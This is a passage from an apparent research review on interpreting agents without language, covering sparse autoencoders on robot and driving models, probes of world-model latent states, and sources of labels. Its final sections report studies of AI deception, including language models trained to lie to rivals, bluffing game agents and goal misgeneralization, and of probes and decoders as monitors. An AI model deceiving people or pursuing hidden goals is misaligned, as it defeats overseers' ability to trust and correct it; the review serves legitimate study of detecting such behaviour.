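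The Sokoban agent can correct its course in a similar way. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route, the agent could form a new plan around it. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, the plan changed in three of five examples. They presumably repeated the "never" edit at every step because the short route remained visible and the agent could have planned along it again. But if an edit makes the agent push a box into a corner, no later plan can get the box out.

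### Robots

Researchers have recently applied the tools to vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. These experiments test what happens when the output is movement instead of text, but not whether the tools need attention, because the models are transformers.

In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues trained SAEs on two such models, OpenVLA and π0.5. They first replaced the activation at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction and let a simulated robot attempt its tasks. OpenVLA's success rate fell from 68.0% to between 0.0% and 0.2% when they did this at any of the three earlier layers they tested, and to 34.8% when they did it at the last. The SAEs had nevertheless captured at least 91% of the variation in the activations.

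Closed-loop feedback helps explain the failure. OpenVLA describes each movement with seven tokens, each with 256 possible values, so a small error can result in the wrong value, and these errors compound over many movements. The robot typically ends up hardly moving, so the camera image stays the same and the model keeps outputting almost no movement. The model π0.5 outputs smooth sequences of movements instead of tokens, and its success rate stayed above 95%.

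To edit one feature without adding the SAE's reconstruction error, Jin and colleagues multiplied the feature's activity z by a factor α and added only the resulting difference:

h + (α − 1)·z·d

Here d is the feature's dictionary entry. They tested features whose activity changed at key moments in the robot's movement, such as a grasp, and compared them with random features. The table gives the success rate after they set one feature to zero. For π0.5, which has a vision-language part and an "action expert" that produces the movements, the range is over four layers.

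| Part edited | No edit | Features tied to key moments | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, last layer | 68.0% | 48.8% | 68.7% |
| π0.5, vision-language part | about 97% | 94.2–96.0% | 95.8–96.3% |
| π0.5, action expert | 96.4% | 0.0–15.2% | 73.0–95.7% |

The models clearly use some of these features, but making a robot fail is much easier than making it do something else. In OpenVLA and the action expert, removing a feature chosen for one task reduced performance on other tasks by about as much. So the features seem to support skills that many tasks share rather than the pursuit of a particular object.

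Gentler edits could change how the robot did a task. Multiplying one action-expert feature by 1.5 made a simulated arm lift a bowl 6.1 cm higher on average, and editing another made it lift the bowl 7.2 cm higher. All 50 attempts still succeeded. The first feature came from the random sample, so finding it didn't require the method for choosing features. Earlier work by Häon and colleagues had also linked directions in such models to the arm's speed and height.

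The closest test of changing a robot's target used a real arm told to approach either red or yellow chips. Strongly suppressing certain features in a late layer of the action expert left the arm further from the chips it was meant to approach, but Jin and colleagues could not reliably choose which colour it went to. They also kept the edits small, because strong ones can cause large movements that could injure people nearby. In simulation, success rose from near zero to normal over a narrow range of the edit strength α, which leaves little room for error.

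### A driving planner that never drives

Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, applied SAEs to a planner that proposes 50 paths for the next five seconds and picks the one with the best predicted score. The planner has transformer layers but no language model. The SAE features fell into four groups, each containing features that tended to be active together. Gagvani and colleagues could tell from the most active group whether the car was supposed to go straight, turn left or turn right, with 98.3% accuracy.

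This is less surprising than it sounds, because the planner receives the intended route as an input. Most scenes also involved going straight. The accuracies for the three routes (99.8%, 92.9% and 86.4%) imply that always answering "straight" would have been right roughly 80% to 90% of the time. The features also contain visual information. When the team varied the image, the route and the car's recent motion separately, about a third of the variation in the features depended on the image, alone or in combination with the other inputs.

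A match between features and behaviour can also come from the way researchers train the SAE. In *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied a small transformer that has to work out which of two hidden rules governs a sorting game. They trained the SAE partly to predict the agent's actions, so some match was likely. One feature was active when the agent opened a game by putting a circle in the bucket that only one of the rules allows. This looks like a feature for testing a hypothesis, but they didn't edit it to see whether the agent's strategy would change.

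Gagvani and colleagues edited their planner's activations. First they altered camera images, for example by turning a green traffic light red or inserting a stop sign, and recorded which features changed. Then they amplified those features on the original images. If a feature represents a reason to stop, it should become more active when the red light appears, and amplifying it should make the planner brake. The two effects agreed in direction in 61% of cases, compared with about 50% by chance. Their sizes had a correlation of 0.172, so one explains only about 3% of the variation in the other. Some features that respond to a red light evidently have little effect on braking.

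All these tests were open-loop, so the planner proposed a path for a recorded scene and no car followed it. In a moving car, an edit that caused braking would change the planner's next inputs, because the car's speed would drop and the camera would show a different scene. The planner might then speed up again, as in the example where the robot corrects half of each error, or the car might stop in traffic and stay there, as OpenVLA's robot did.

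## What do the latent states of learned world models contain?

The Sokoban agents plan without a world model. An agent that has one turns its observations into a latent state, a list of numbers that summarises the situation, and predicts how each action will change that state:

z(t) = E(observations so far)

ẑ(t+1) = G(z(t), a(t))

Here E is an encoder, G is a dynamics network and a(t) is the action. An agent can apply G repeatedly to compare plans without carrying them out. If researchers could read the predicted states, they could check what an agent predicts its plan will do. Whether they can read these states depends largely on how developers train E and G.

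### Three training aims

Unlike AlphaZero, MuZero doesn't receive the rules of a game, so it has to learn its own model. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, trained it in four steps:

1. Encode the observations up to some moment in a recorded game.
2. Apply G to the next five actions that the agent took.
3. At each step, predict the reward, the value (the expected future reward) and the policy (the probability of each move).
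4. Compare these predictions with the rewards that followed, the later results and the move probabilities from the search.

The loss is the sum of these errors, plus a small penalty on large weights. None of its terms compares the latent state with the screen. If a cloud drifts across the background and never affects the score, MuZero can leave it out of the latent state and play just as well.

Dreamer's latent state consists of the recurrent state of a GRU and a set of discrete variables. Dreamer learns to predict rewards, but it also trains a decoder to reconstruct the observation from the latent state. If the observation includes a cloud, leaving it out of the latent state would increase the loss even if the cloud doesn't affect rewards, so training encourages the network to encode it.

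Joint-embedding models, such as V-JEPA 2 and LeWorldModel, have no decoder. They predict the embedding, meaning the encoder's output, of a later observation or of a hidden part of a video. For a model that predicts one step ahead, the loss has the form

‖ẑ(t+1) − z(t+1)‖² + λ·R(z)

If LeWorldModel were trained only to minimise prediction error, its encoder could make the embeddings perfectly predictable by always outputting zeros. A second loss term, R, prevents this by pushing the embeddings towards a Gaussian distribution with equal spread in every direction. To keep both terms low, the encoder has to capture information that varies and that the model can predict, such as the position of a steadily drifting cloud, rather than random flicker.

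### Pictures from MuZero's latent states

Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, decoded MuZero's latent states into pictures for 9×9 Go, Gomoku (five in a row), Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong. They trained a decoder together with each MuZero model, adding a reconstruction loss to MuZero's usual training loss. For the three Atari games, they also added a consistency loss, which pulls each predicted latent state towards the encoder's output for the real observation.

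The results therefore can't show what MuZero stores when it is trained to predict only reward, value and policy. Adding the decoder made little difference to play in most of the games. In Breakout, for example, the average score was 359 with it and 383 without it. But a model could store more accurate information about the background without playing better. A cleaner test would be to train a decoder on a finished MuZero model without changing the model.

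The decoder accurately placed the stones in Go and Gomoku on familiar positions. In Atari, it got most outlines right but missed the ball in Breakout and blurred the ghosts in Ms. Pacman. An agent could hardly score 359 in Breakout without tracking the ball, so the latent state probably contained information about the ball in some form. The ball covers only a few pixels, so a decoder can leave it out and still get nearly all the other pixels right.

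The decoded pictures became less accurate as the model predicted further ahead. After 20 steps, the Go and Gomoku boards were blurry, and in Atari the small moving objects had the most errors. In the board games, the pictures still roughly followed the real game even when the model predicted the whole game from its first position. In Atari, they did so only when the model started predicting five steps earlier, which is as far ahead as the models predicted in training.

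MuZero can play well despite this drift because its search averages many estimates. If the true value of a move is 0.5 and three estimates are 0.8, 0.2 and 0.5, their average is 0.5 even though two of them are off by 0.3. Guei and colleagues found that averaging reduced the error in Go but made no difference in Pong, where the errors were mostly in the same direction. Larger searches improved play in Go and Gomoku, but beyond thousands of simulations they made it worse in Breakout and Ms. Pacman.

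A monitor that decoded MuZero's search tree would also find positions that can't occur in a real game. In Gomoku, the search sometimes put a stone on an occupied point or continued after a player had won. The decoded boards were blurry in these cases, but the predicted values stayed accurate for about ten moves after the end of the game. A decoded board and a predicted value from the same latent state can therefore differ in reliability.

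### Predictions for unfamiliar actions

MuZero's own training aim gives a stricter test, because the model should at least predict rewards correctly. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, took sequences of actions and calculated the rewards they would really earn:

r(t) + γ·r(t+1) + γ²·r(t+2) + …

Researchers added up the actual rewards from a sequence of actions, using a factor γ below 1 to give later rewards less weight, and compared the total with the same sum over the rewards that MuZero's model predicted. In Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a cart), Lunar Lander and Breakout, the model's errors were close to zero over short sequences and grew with length. They were also larger for sequences that the agent was unlikely to choose.

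This limits what the search can find. When He and colleagues removed the policy's guidance, so that the search favoured no action in advance, planning with the learned model failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. The policy normally keeps the search close to actions the agent has often taken, where the model is more accurate. Schrittwieser and colleagues had found that, with this guidance, MuZero's search in Go matched a search with the exact rules, even with about 100 times the search time used in training.

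A safety team might use such a model to predict what would happen if the agent did something it had never done, such as switching off a safeguard. The model's predictions are likely to be least accurate for these actions, even if the team can decode its latent states well.

### The ball and the paddle in two Atari models

IRIS and DIAMOND learn to predict the next frame, and representing every object on the screen directly helps with that. Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, trained linear and non-linear probes on 10,000 frames each from Breakout and Pong, taking the true positions from the game's memory. The table gives R², the share of variation explained, for Breakout at the best layer. A negative R² means the probe did worse than always guessing the average.

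| Quantity | Raw pixels, linear | IRIS, linear | IRIS, non-linear | DIAMOND, linear | DIAMOND, non-linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, horizontal position | −1.31 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Ball, vertical position | −0.48 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Paddle position | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Score | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The linear probes came within 0.06 of the non-linear ones in IRIS and within 0.10 in DIAMOND. The near-perfect results for the paddle and the score provide little information about either model, because a linear probe could read both from the raw pixels.

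The ball is a better test, although the pixel baseline may be misleadingly weak. A 64×64 colour image has 12,288 numbers, and each probe had only 8,000 training frames, so the pixel probe could easily have overfitted. In IRIS, most of the linearly readable information about the ball comes from the part that compresses the image into tokens. A probe on that part's output reached an R² of 0.83 for horizontal position, and the transformer that predicts the game raised this by only 0.02.

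The choice of layer matters much more in DIAMOND. In one of its later layers, a linear probe for the ball's horizontal position in Breakout scored −0.27 and a non-linear probe scored 0.91. A researcher who tried only linear probes there would have concluded that the information was missing. In Pong, the linear probe scored 0.95 at the same layer. Both games are simple and two-dimensional, but Breakout was difficult enough to make the linear probe fail.

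Zhang also tested whether IRIS uses the directions that the probes found, but only in Breakout and at one of the model's ten transformer layers. Zhang added a·w to that layer's activations, where w is the probe's direction scaled to length 1, and measured the KL divergence between the next-token predictions with and without this addition. The correlation between the size of a and the KL divergence was at least 0.96.

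Almost any direction could produce that number, so it isn't strong evidence that the ball's direction is special. For small pushes, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the push, so pushes of 1, 2, 3 and 4 would change the output by amounts in the ratio 1, 4, 9 and 16. The correlation between these two lists is 0.98. Showing that the ball's direction is special would require comparing it with random directions, and Zhang doesn't report such a comparison.

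The effects were also small. At a push of 40, the divergence was 0.002 for the ball and 0.033 for the paddle, whereas replacing the most important image token gave more than 1. The correlation does not show whether the prediction changed as intended. A convincing test of steering would push along the direction for "ball further right" and check whether the ball appears further right in the predicted frame.

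### Good control with poor predictions

In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) probed DreamerV3, LeWorldModel and TD-MPC2, an agent that learns from rewards without reconstructing its observations. They used three simple simulated tasks: swinging up a pendulum, swinging up a pole on a moving cart, and reaching a target with a two-jointed arm.

A good world model should give the same latent state by two routes. One route takes H real steps and encodes what the agent observes. The other encodes the starting situation and applies G to the same H actions. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider measured the agreement as

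LRC(H) = R² between z(H) and ẑ(H)

where LRC stands for latent rollout consistency and 100% is perfect. On the cart task after ten steps, DreamerV3 scored 63.8% when it learned from images and 95.2% when it received the true positions and velocities. TD-MPC2 scored 29.6% and 97.4%.

The agents could still earn high rewards. One version of TD-MPC2, which received a single image and the true velocities, earned 865, close to the 878 of the version that received the full state, even though its consistency after 30 steps was only 5.0%. Its policy and value networks may make up for the poor predictions. LeWorldModel, which learned from images, reached 96.7% consistency after ten steps but earned only 151, perhaps because swinging the pole up takes much longer than ten steps.

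An encoder that outputs almost nothing can also have high consistency, because its output is easy to predict. The team therefore trained non-linear probes to recover the physical state and compared their errors with those of probes trained on shuffled labels. Position errors were mostly between 0% and 7% of the shuffled-label errors, and velocity errors were between 3% and 22%.

Velocity is harder because one image doesn't show it. When TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel received one image instead of three, the velocity error rose to about 130% of the baseline. Supplying the true velocities cut the error to between 1% and 2% and made both models' predictions more consistent, but didn't help DreamerV3.

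These results show that a probe can decode physical quantities from DreamerV3, but they don't show that editing those quantities can steer the agent. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider also cite a 2025 workshop paper by Sobotka and colleagues, who reverse-engineered DreamerV3's memory.

### Mass, drag and stiffness

Some physical quantities don't appear in any image, even a series of them, until objects interact. Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Can Latent World Models Know?*, built a simulation in which a robot finger pushes objects that look identical but differ in mass, drag and stiffness. A gliding object slows down according to its drag γ:

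speed(t) = speed(0)·e^(−γt)

Mass determines how much a push changes an object's velocity. Stiffness mostly affects the contact force on the finger and hardly changes the object's path.

Tan and colleagues trained small joint-embedding models that differed in which sensory inputs they received and which they predicted. The table gives R² for linear probes on sequences that mostly involve contact. "All" means images, touch, and the finger's position and velocity.

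| Model receives | Model predicts, besides embeddings | Mass | Drag | Stiffness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Nothing else | 0.13 | 0.07 | −0.03 |
| All | Nothing else | 0.21 | 0.14 | −0.01 |
| Images | Touch | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.43 |
| All | Touch, finger position and velocity | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.50 |

Stiffness became decodable when a model had to predict touch, but not when it only received touch as input. The second model's inputs contained enough information to estimate stiffness, since a separate network trained on them to do so reached 0.78. The form of the loss explains the difference. With squared error, the best prediction is the average outcome given what the latent state contains, so storing a quantity lowers the loss only if it changes that average. Stiffness strongly affects future touch but barely affects future images.

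How far ahead the model predicts matters for the same reason. An object that moves one pixel per step will be one pixel away in the next frame but up to 16 pixels away after 16 steps, so an error in its velocity causes a much larger prediction error over the longer period. In one comparison, adding predictions for 4 and 16 steps ahead raised the probe's R² from 0.05 to 0.90 for position and from 0.11 to 0.35 for velocity. The horizon isn't the only influence, since with a weaker Gaussian term the position score was already 0.85 with one-step prediction.

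Training can remove information that was easy to read beforehand. On recordings from a real robot arm, a linear probe on an untrained encoder that received force measurements could read the current force with an R² of 0.91. After the model was trained only to predict embeddings, the R² fell to −0.16. When the model also had to predict force and the arm's pose, the R² was 0.88. Developers who want to monitor a quantity should consider training the model to predict it, and shouldn't assume that a sensor's data will still be readable after training.

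### Do forecasts follow the physics?

A decodable quantity may still have no effect on a model's forecasts. Tan and colleagues tested this by comparing how the forecast and the true outcome change with the quantity:

S = (change in forecast per unit of drag) / (change in outcome per unit of drag)

A score of 1 means that the forecast responds to drag as the simulated physics does, and 0 means that drag has no effect on the forecast. The model that received and predicted everything scored 1.04 for gliding objects, even though probes on the contact sequences could barely read drag. Probes read drag much better from the same model during glides, so the failure was partly due to when the researchers probed it.

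Another model had extra training targets designed to make the physical quantities easy to read. Probes read drag almost perfectly from it during glides, but it wrongly predicted that objects with more drag would travel further. The extra targets also raised the probe score for mass from 0.10 to 0.48, yet the model's error in predicting the effect of a push rose from 0.68 to 0.72, where 1 is the error of a model that predicts no effect.

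The forecasting part of the network caused some of the error. Tan and colleagues froze this second model and trained new forecasting networks on top of it. Training them to predict the effect of a push, instead of future embeddings, reduced the error from 0.34 to 0.19. The latent state therefore contained enough information for a better forecast than the usual training produced.

These experiments varied the objects but did not edit the activations. In *Interpreting physics in video world models*, Joseph and colleagues (2026) did edit activations, in a study of two video models, V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2. According to Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, the study combined probes at each layer, an analysis of subspaces, and targeted ablations, which remove chosen parts of the activation. The ablations go beyond decoding, but the study treated both models as encoders that process video without acting,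 and it did not test their predictions of the future. It therefore cannot show whether editing a physical quantity would correctly change an agent's predictions.

### Latent states that are easier to read

Developers can also try to train a model to have interpretable latent states. Kuang, Dagade and colleagues (2026) did this in *LpWM* using sparsity, the principle behind SAEs. Their model resembles LeWorldModel, but its encoder ends in a ReLU, and the term R pushes the latent states towards a distribution with many zeros.

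An extreme case shows why sparsity might help. Suppose a robot is in a corridor of three squares, and its latent state has one entry per square. On the second square, the state is (0, 1, 0). Moving right changes it to (0, 0, 1), which a fixed matrix can predict by shifting every entry one place to the right. With enough entries, a separate matrix for each action can approximate very complicated movement. But the number of entries grows quickly with the number of variables, and dividing each of four variables into ten intervals already takes 10,000 entries. LpWM uses a much less extreme code, in which roughly 30% to 65% of the entries are active at once, while an SAE usually has a far smaller share active.

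In a navigation task where different zones push the agent in different directions, the set of active entries identified the zone with 94% to 99% accuracy. The sizes of those entries were better than the set for decoding the agent's exact position. The set also changed at zone boundaries when the images didn't show them, so the model must have learned the zones from how the agent moved. With randomly chosen goals and four zones, the model's plans succeeded 84.7% of the time, compared with 65.3% for LeWorldModel.

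This division didn't appear on its own in a task where a robot arm moves a cube. Changes in the set of active entries correlated at 0.87 with the arm's movement but only 0.05 with whether the gripper was touching the cube, so someone using them to monitor contact would mainly have detected motion. Adding a loss that discouraged rapid changes in the set raised the correlation with contact to 0.61. Kuang and colleagues also found that the planning advantage largely disappeared when the dynamics network was powerful enough.

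*DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) instead rotates the latent states, usually after training. It starts from a theoretical result that joint-embedding models with a Gaussian term like LeWorldModel's recover the true variables of the world only up to an unknown rotation. This holds under certain assumptions, including that those variables are Gaussian. A Gaussian with equal spread in every direction looks the same after any rotation, so every rotation gives the same loss.

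Suppose the true variables are the positions of a cup and a knife, and the model's two latent entries are

(cup + knife)/√2 and (cup − knife)/√2

In the mixed version, raising the first entry by 1 moves both the cup and the knife by 0.71. DSReg searches for the rotation in which each entry affects as few parts of the observation as possible, by minimising the sum of the effect sizes. If the cup affects only one pixel and the knife only another, the unmixed entries have two effects of size 1, totalling 2, while the mixed entries have four effects of size 0.71, totalling 2.83. DSReg therefore selects the unmixed version without any labels.

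The method fails if two variables affect exactly the same parts of the observation. Zheng and colleagues prove that in all other cases, the ideal version of the method, which counts effects instead of adding up their sizes, recovers each variable up to order and sign. On encoders trained from simple rendered images, the practical version separated the variables about as well as a rotation fitted with the true labels. They haven't tested it on a physical robot.

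A linear probe works equally well before and after a rotation, as with AlexNet's channels. DSReg's benefit is that researchers can find and edit single variables without labels. But a rotation can't restore information the encoder has lost, and the theory assumes that training has captured the whole state. LeWorldModel's trouble with velocity and the poor readout of stiffness in similar models suggest that this assumption can fail even in simple simulations.

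## Where do labels come from when an agent has no language?

Most probes and steering vectors need examples that someone has already sorted, such as mazes with and without cheese. With a language model, researchers can write a prompt that tells it to be honest in one run and to deceive in another, then use the instruction as the label. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports that probes trained this way detected strategic deception in new settings with scores of 0.96 to 0.999, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If real examples are scarce, a second language model can write more. *AgentDecept* (2026), a test of deception in agents that use software tools, takes some labels from judgements of real runs and others from honest and deceptive dialogues that Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote.

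A maze or chess agent takes no instructions, so researchers can't get labels by asking it to be honest. They have used six other sources: simulator variables, programmed functions, paired environments, the agent's later actions, annotation, and features they name only after finding them.

### Simulator variables

A game's program already stores the position of every object, so it can label millions of frames exactly and with almost no extra work. The labels for ball and paddle positions in Breakout came from the game's program. The usual problem with such labels is that the network may store the same information in a different form.

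The clearest example is Othello-GPT, a small transformer that Li and colleagues trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from the moves so far. Its tokens are the 60 playable squares, and it never sees the board. Li and colleagues labelled each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes predicted these labels poorly and non-linear probes predicted them well, so Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board non-linearly. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) changed the labels to "mine", "yours" and "empty", from the viewpoint of the player to move.

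| Method | Labels | Accuracy at the best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Guess each square's most common state at that point in the game | Black, white, empty | 61.8% |
| Linear probe | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Non-linear probe | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear probe | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

The choice of labels can determine whether a linear probe works. Suppose the activation has two numbers, m and t. For a given disc, m is 1 if it belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, while t is 1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. A black disc then gives (1, 1) on Black's turn and (−1, −1) on White's, while a white disc gives (−1, 1) and (1, −1). No straight line separates the black points from the white ones, so a linear probe can't recover the colour. A non-linear probe can, because the colour is the product m·t. If the labels are "mine" and "yours" instead,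 a linear probe can read them directly from m. The 75% probably comes mostly from empty squares, which are the same under both sets of labels.

The directions found with the new labels also work for steering. To flip a disc, Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" direction to the residual stream at every layer, then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions had an average of 0.10 errors with the edit and 2.72 without it. Li and colleagues' more complicated editing method gave an average of 0.12.

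A low score from a linear probe is weak evidence that a network represents something non-linearly, because the network may represent it linearly in terms the labels don't capture. With a maze agent, for instance, it would be worth labelling the cheese by its position relative to the agent as well as by the square it occupies.

Labels from prompts can mislead too. *The Truth Was Never Gone* studies models that answer an ally truthfully and a rival falsely. With allies, the true answer is always the one the model is supposed to give, so a probe trained only on these conversations can't learn to tell the two apart. Such probes scored near zero at the final layer on conversations with rivals, where the two are opposites. Probes trained on both kinds of conversation, with the code for the answers randomised, scored 1.000.

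### Programmed functions and paired environments

If the simulator doesn't store a concept, researchers can write a function that computes it, as McGrath and colleagues did for many of their chess concepts. Someone has to know the subject well enough to write the function, but it can then label any number of positions. The programmer's definition may differ slightly from the concept the network represents, so a low probe score could be due to the definition.

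Researchers can also run the network on two scenes that differ in one object and use the object's presence as the label. Mini and colleagues made the cheese vector this way. Jin and colleagues note that Khan and colleagues used a related method on robot-control models, with pairs of inputs that require different actions. Pairs are easy to make in a simulator but harder with a real robot, because someone has to reset the scene. The difference between the two activations also includes everything else about the object, such as its location, so the cheese vector worked only when the cheese was near one place.

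### Later actions and events

An agent's own behaviour can label its earlier activations. For example, the labels for the Sokoban probes came from the moves the agent later made. Collecting these labels only requires running the agent. But they don't record why the agent acted, so a left turn towards cheese gets the same label as a left turn towards a corner.

A robot produces a stream of small movements, so researchers first have to decide which moments count as events. Jin and colleagues did this automatically by finding the smallest set of points that, when joined by straight lines, stays within a fixed distance of the arm's real path. If the arm's height goes 0, 2, 4, 6, 4, 2, 0, the start, the peak and the end are enough, so the peak counts as a key moment. Each run typically had four to seven key moments. They then grouped similar moments using the camera images, the state of the arm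 and gripper, and task progress, and kept only groups that appeared in at least half of a task's runs.

Each SAE feature got a score for how closely its activity around an event matched a spike, a step up or a step down. A feature that goes 0, 0, 0, 5, 5, 5 matches a step up, while one that stays at 5 matches none of these shapes, even though its average activity is higher. In OpenVLA, removing the features with the highest average activity around events cut the success rate by 4.2 percentage points, much less than removing those with high scores.

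This method can only find events that change the arm's path. If an object slips out of the gripper and the arm carries on as before, the method finds no key moment to label. Jin and colleagues suggest adding signals from contact, force and the movement of objects.

### Annotation and names added afterwards

People can label what they see, as they did for the image collections used in network dissection. A vision-language model can do it faster. Jin and colleagues had one give each group of events a short description and a phase, such as approach, contact or release. They used the descriptions to inspect their results but not to choose features, and they caution that the meaning of individual features remains unclear. For example, an annotator may write "reaching for the bowl" when the feature responds to the height of the arm.

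Researchers can also find features first and name them later, as with SAEs. Naming is easier in a language model, where they can read the texts that activate a feature or check which words it makes more likely. A robot policy outputs movements rather than words, so Swann and colleagues manually compared each feature's activity with video of the robot. Jin and colleagues point out that this takes effort for every feature, and that a feature can coincide with an event without affecting it. Many features, including most of the factors in AlphaZero's later blocks, never get a name.

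### Concepts from AlphaZero's search

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for chess concepts that AlphaZero has and human players don't. Because nobody could have labelled these concepts in advance, the researchers took contrasting examples from AlphaZero's search. For each position, they paired the line of play AlphaZero chose with one it had rated lower or visited less.

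They then looked for a direction v that separates the two lines:

minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + …

so that v·h⁺(t) ≥ v·h⁻(t) at every step t

Here h⁺(t) is the activation after t moves of the preferred line, and h⁻(t) is the activation at the same point in the inferior line. If AlphaZero seems to be avoiding something, the inequality is reversed. Finding v is a convex optimisation problem, so any solution that can't be improved by a small change is the best overall. As written, v = 0 would satisfy every condition, so in practice the inequality has to hold by some minimum margin.

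Suppose the preferred line gives (2, 1) then (3, 1), the inferior line gives (1, 1) then (1, 2), and the minimum gap is 1. The direction v = (1, 0) scores the preferred line 2 and 3 and the inferior line 1 and 1, so it meets both conditions, and no smaller vector does. In practice, each direction also had to separate the preferred line from inferior lines that branched off later.

The method could also recover known concepts from labelled positions, sometimes from as few as ten. Schut and colleagues report scores of 0.99 for concepts about pieces and about 0.76 for Stockfish's concepts, where 1 is perfect.

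The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, narrows down the unlabelled candidates by starting from positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one rated 75 points higher than the other, choose different moves. This favours concepts that AlphaZero learned late in training. The paper then applies two filters.

The teachability filter used an earlier version of AlphaZero as a student. For each concept, the researchers collected positions in which the concept vector v separated the preferred line from an inferior one, and chose a student that agreed with the final network on fewer than 20% of them. They trained the student to copy the final network on some of these positions and tested it on the rest. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts. Students learned the concepts faster from these positions than from random ones. But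 they also improved more on random positions, so part of the benefit was not specific to the concepts.

To filter for novelty, Schut and colleagues ran AlphaZero's games and grandmasters' games through AlphaZero's network and found the main directions in which each set of activations varied. They kept a concept only if the directions from AlphaZero's games always reconstructed v more accurately than the same number of directions from human games. This removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first filter. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both. A concept can pass the novelty filter because it rarely comes up in grandmasters' games, so passing doesn't prove that grandmasters don't know it.

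### What four grandmasters can show

Schut and colleagues then tried to teach the concepts to four grandmasters, all of whom had held world championship titles. Each worked on a different set of three or four concepts and was not told what the concepts were. The grandmasters first solved puzzles based on their concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

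| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero moved it two squares further, which provoked a pawn move that weakened Black's king, and then brought it back to the grandmaster's square. The weakness made a later queen sacrifice work. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved 0 of 4 puzzles beforehand and 2 of 4 afterward. But Schut and colleagues concede that it isn't obvious what the puzzles for this concept have in common.

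Overall, correct answers rose from 13 of 52 to 24 of 51. Scores improved on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. If improvement and decline were equally likely, there would be about a 5% chance of improvement on at least eight of the ten concepts that changed. The paper reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because any set of whole-number changes that fits these results gives a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain could still be real, but it is much less certain than the paper implies.

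A larger problem is that the grandmaster study had no control condition. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, or the players may have learned to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities and call the study a proof of concept. A better test would teach some players with AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles, similar to the comparison with random positions used for the student networks. The study gives modest evidence that experts can learn to choose AlphaZero's moves more often, and weaker evidence that they learned the particular concepts. The approach also needs an agent that searches, because the search supplies the labels.

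### Deception and hidden goals

Deception is harder to label because no simulator stores it. A card game's program records that a card is a seven, but not whether the player wants the opponent to think it is a king. One solution is to define deception by behaviour. *The Point of No Return* (2026) uses a game in which players put cards face down and claim that all the cards have a certain rank. A move counts as deceptive if any card doesn't match the claim. The players in the study are language models, but the rule would work for any network that can choose cards. However, it would also label a player that chose cards at random as deceptive. A probe could also score perfectly just by comparing the cards with the claimed rank.

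People can also identify bluffs by watching games. In Stratego, players can't see the ranks of each other's pieces. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes how the program DeepNash chased an opponent's 8 with a hidden piece of rank 2, as if that piece were the 10. The opponent sent its Spy, which can capture a 10, after the piece and lost the Spy. This looks like deception, but the move alone doesn't show whether the network represents what its opponent believes.

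Researchers can instead train agents to deceive. In *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* (2022), one team has to work out every player's role. Its members gave the true roles an average probability of 0.707 when their opponents had no incentive to deceive, and 0.617 when their opponents had one. A player who knew only its own role and how many players had each role would average 0.659. The deceptive opponents therefore left the team worse informed than if it had seen nothing of the game, and checking for this is a good behavioural test of deception.

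To label an agent's hidden goal, researchers need situations in which the intended goal and the suspected one lead to different behaviour. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) found that an agent playing Pong can learn to watch the opponent's paddle instead of the ball, because the paddle follows the ball. Moving the paddle away from the ball would show which one the agent follows. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes an agent that was meant to visit coloured spheres in a certain order but learned to follow another player. It kept doing so when that player took the wrong route and the agent received negative rewards.

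The most useful test agents for this purpose may be those in Brown and Young's (2026) *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 298 convolutional agents to reach objects of particular shapes and colours in mazes, often with one goal first and another later. They then placed two objects in each maze and recorded which one the agent reached first, with 100 runs for each of 276 pairs. For agents trained without distracting objects, a single score for each object correctly predicted the preferred one in 89.7% of pairs held back for testing. Preferences from the first stage of training often survived the second, even when the second goal didn't share the preferred feature.

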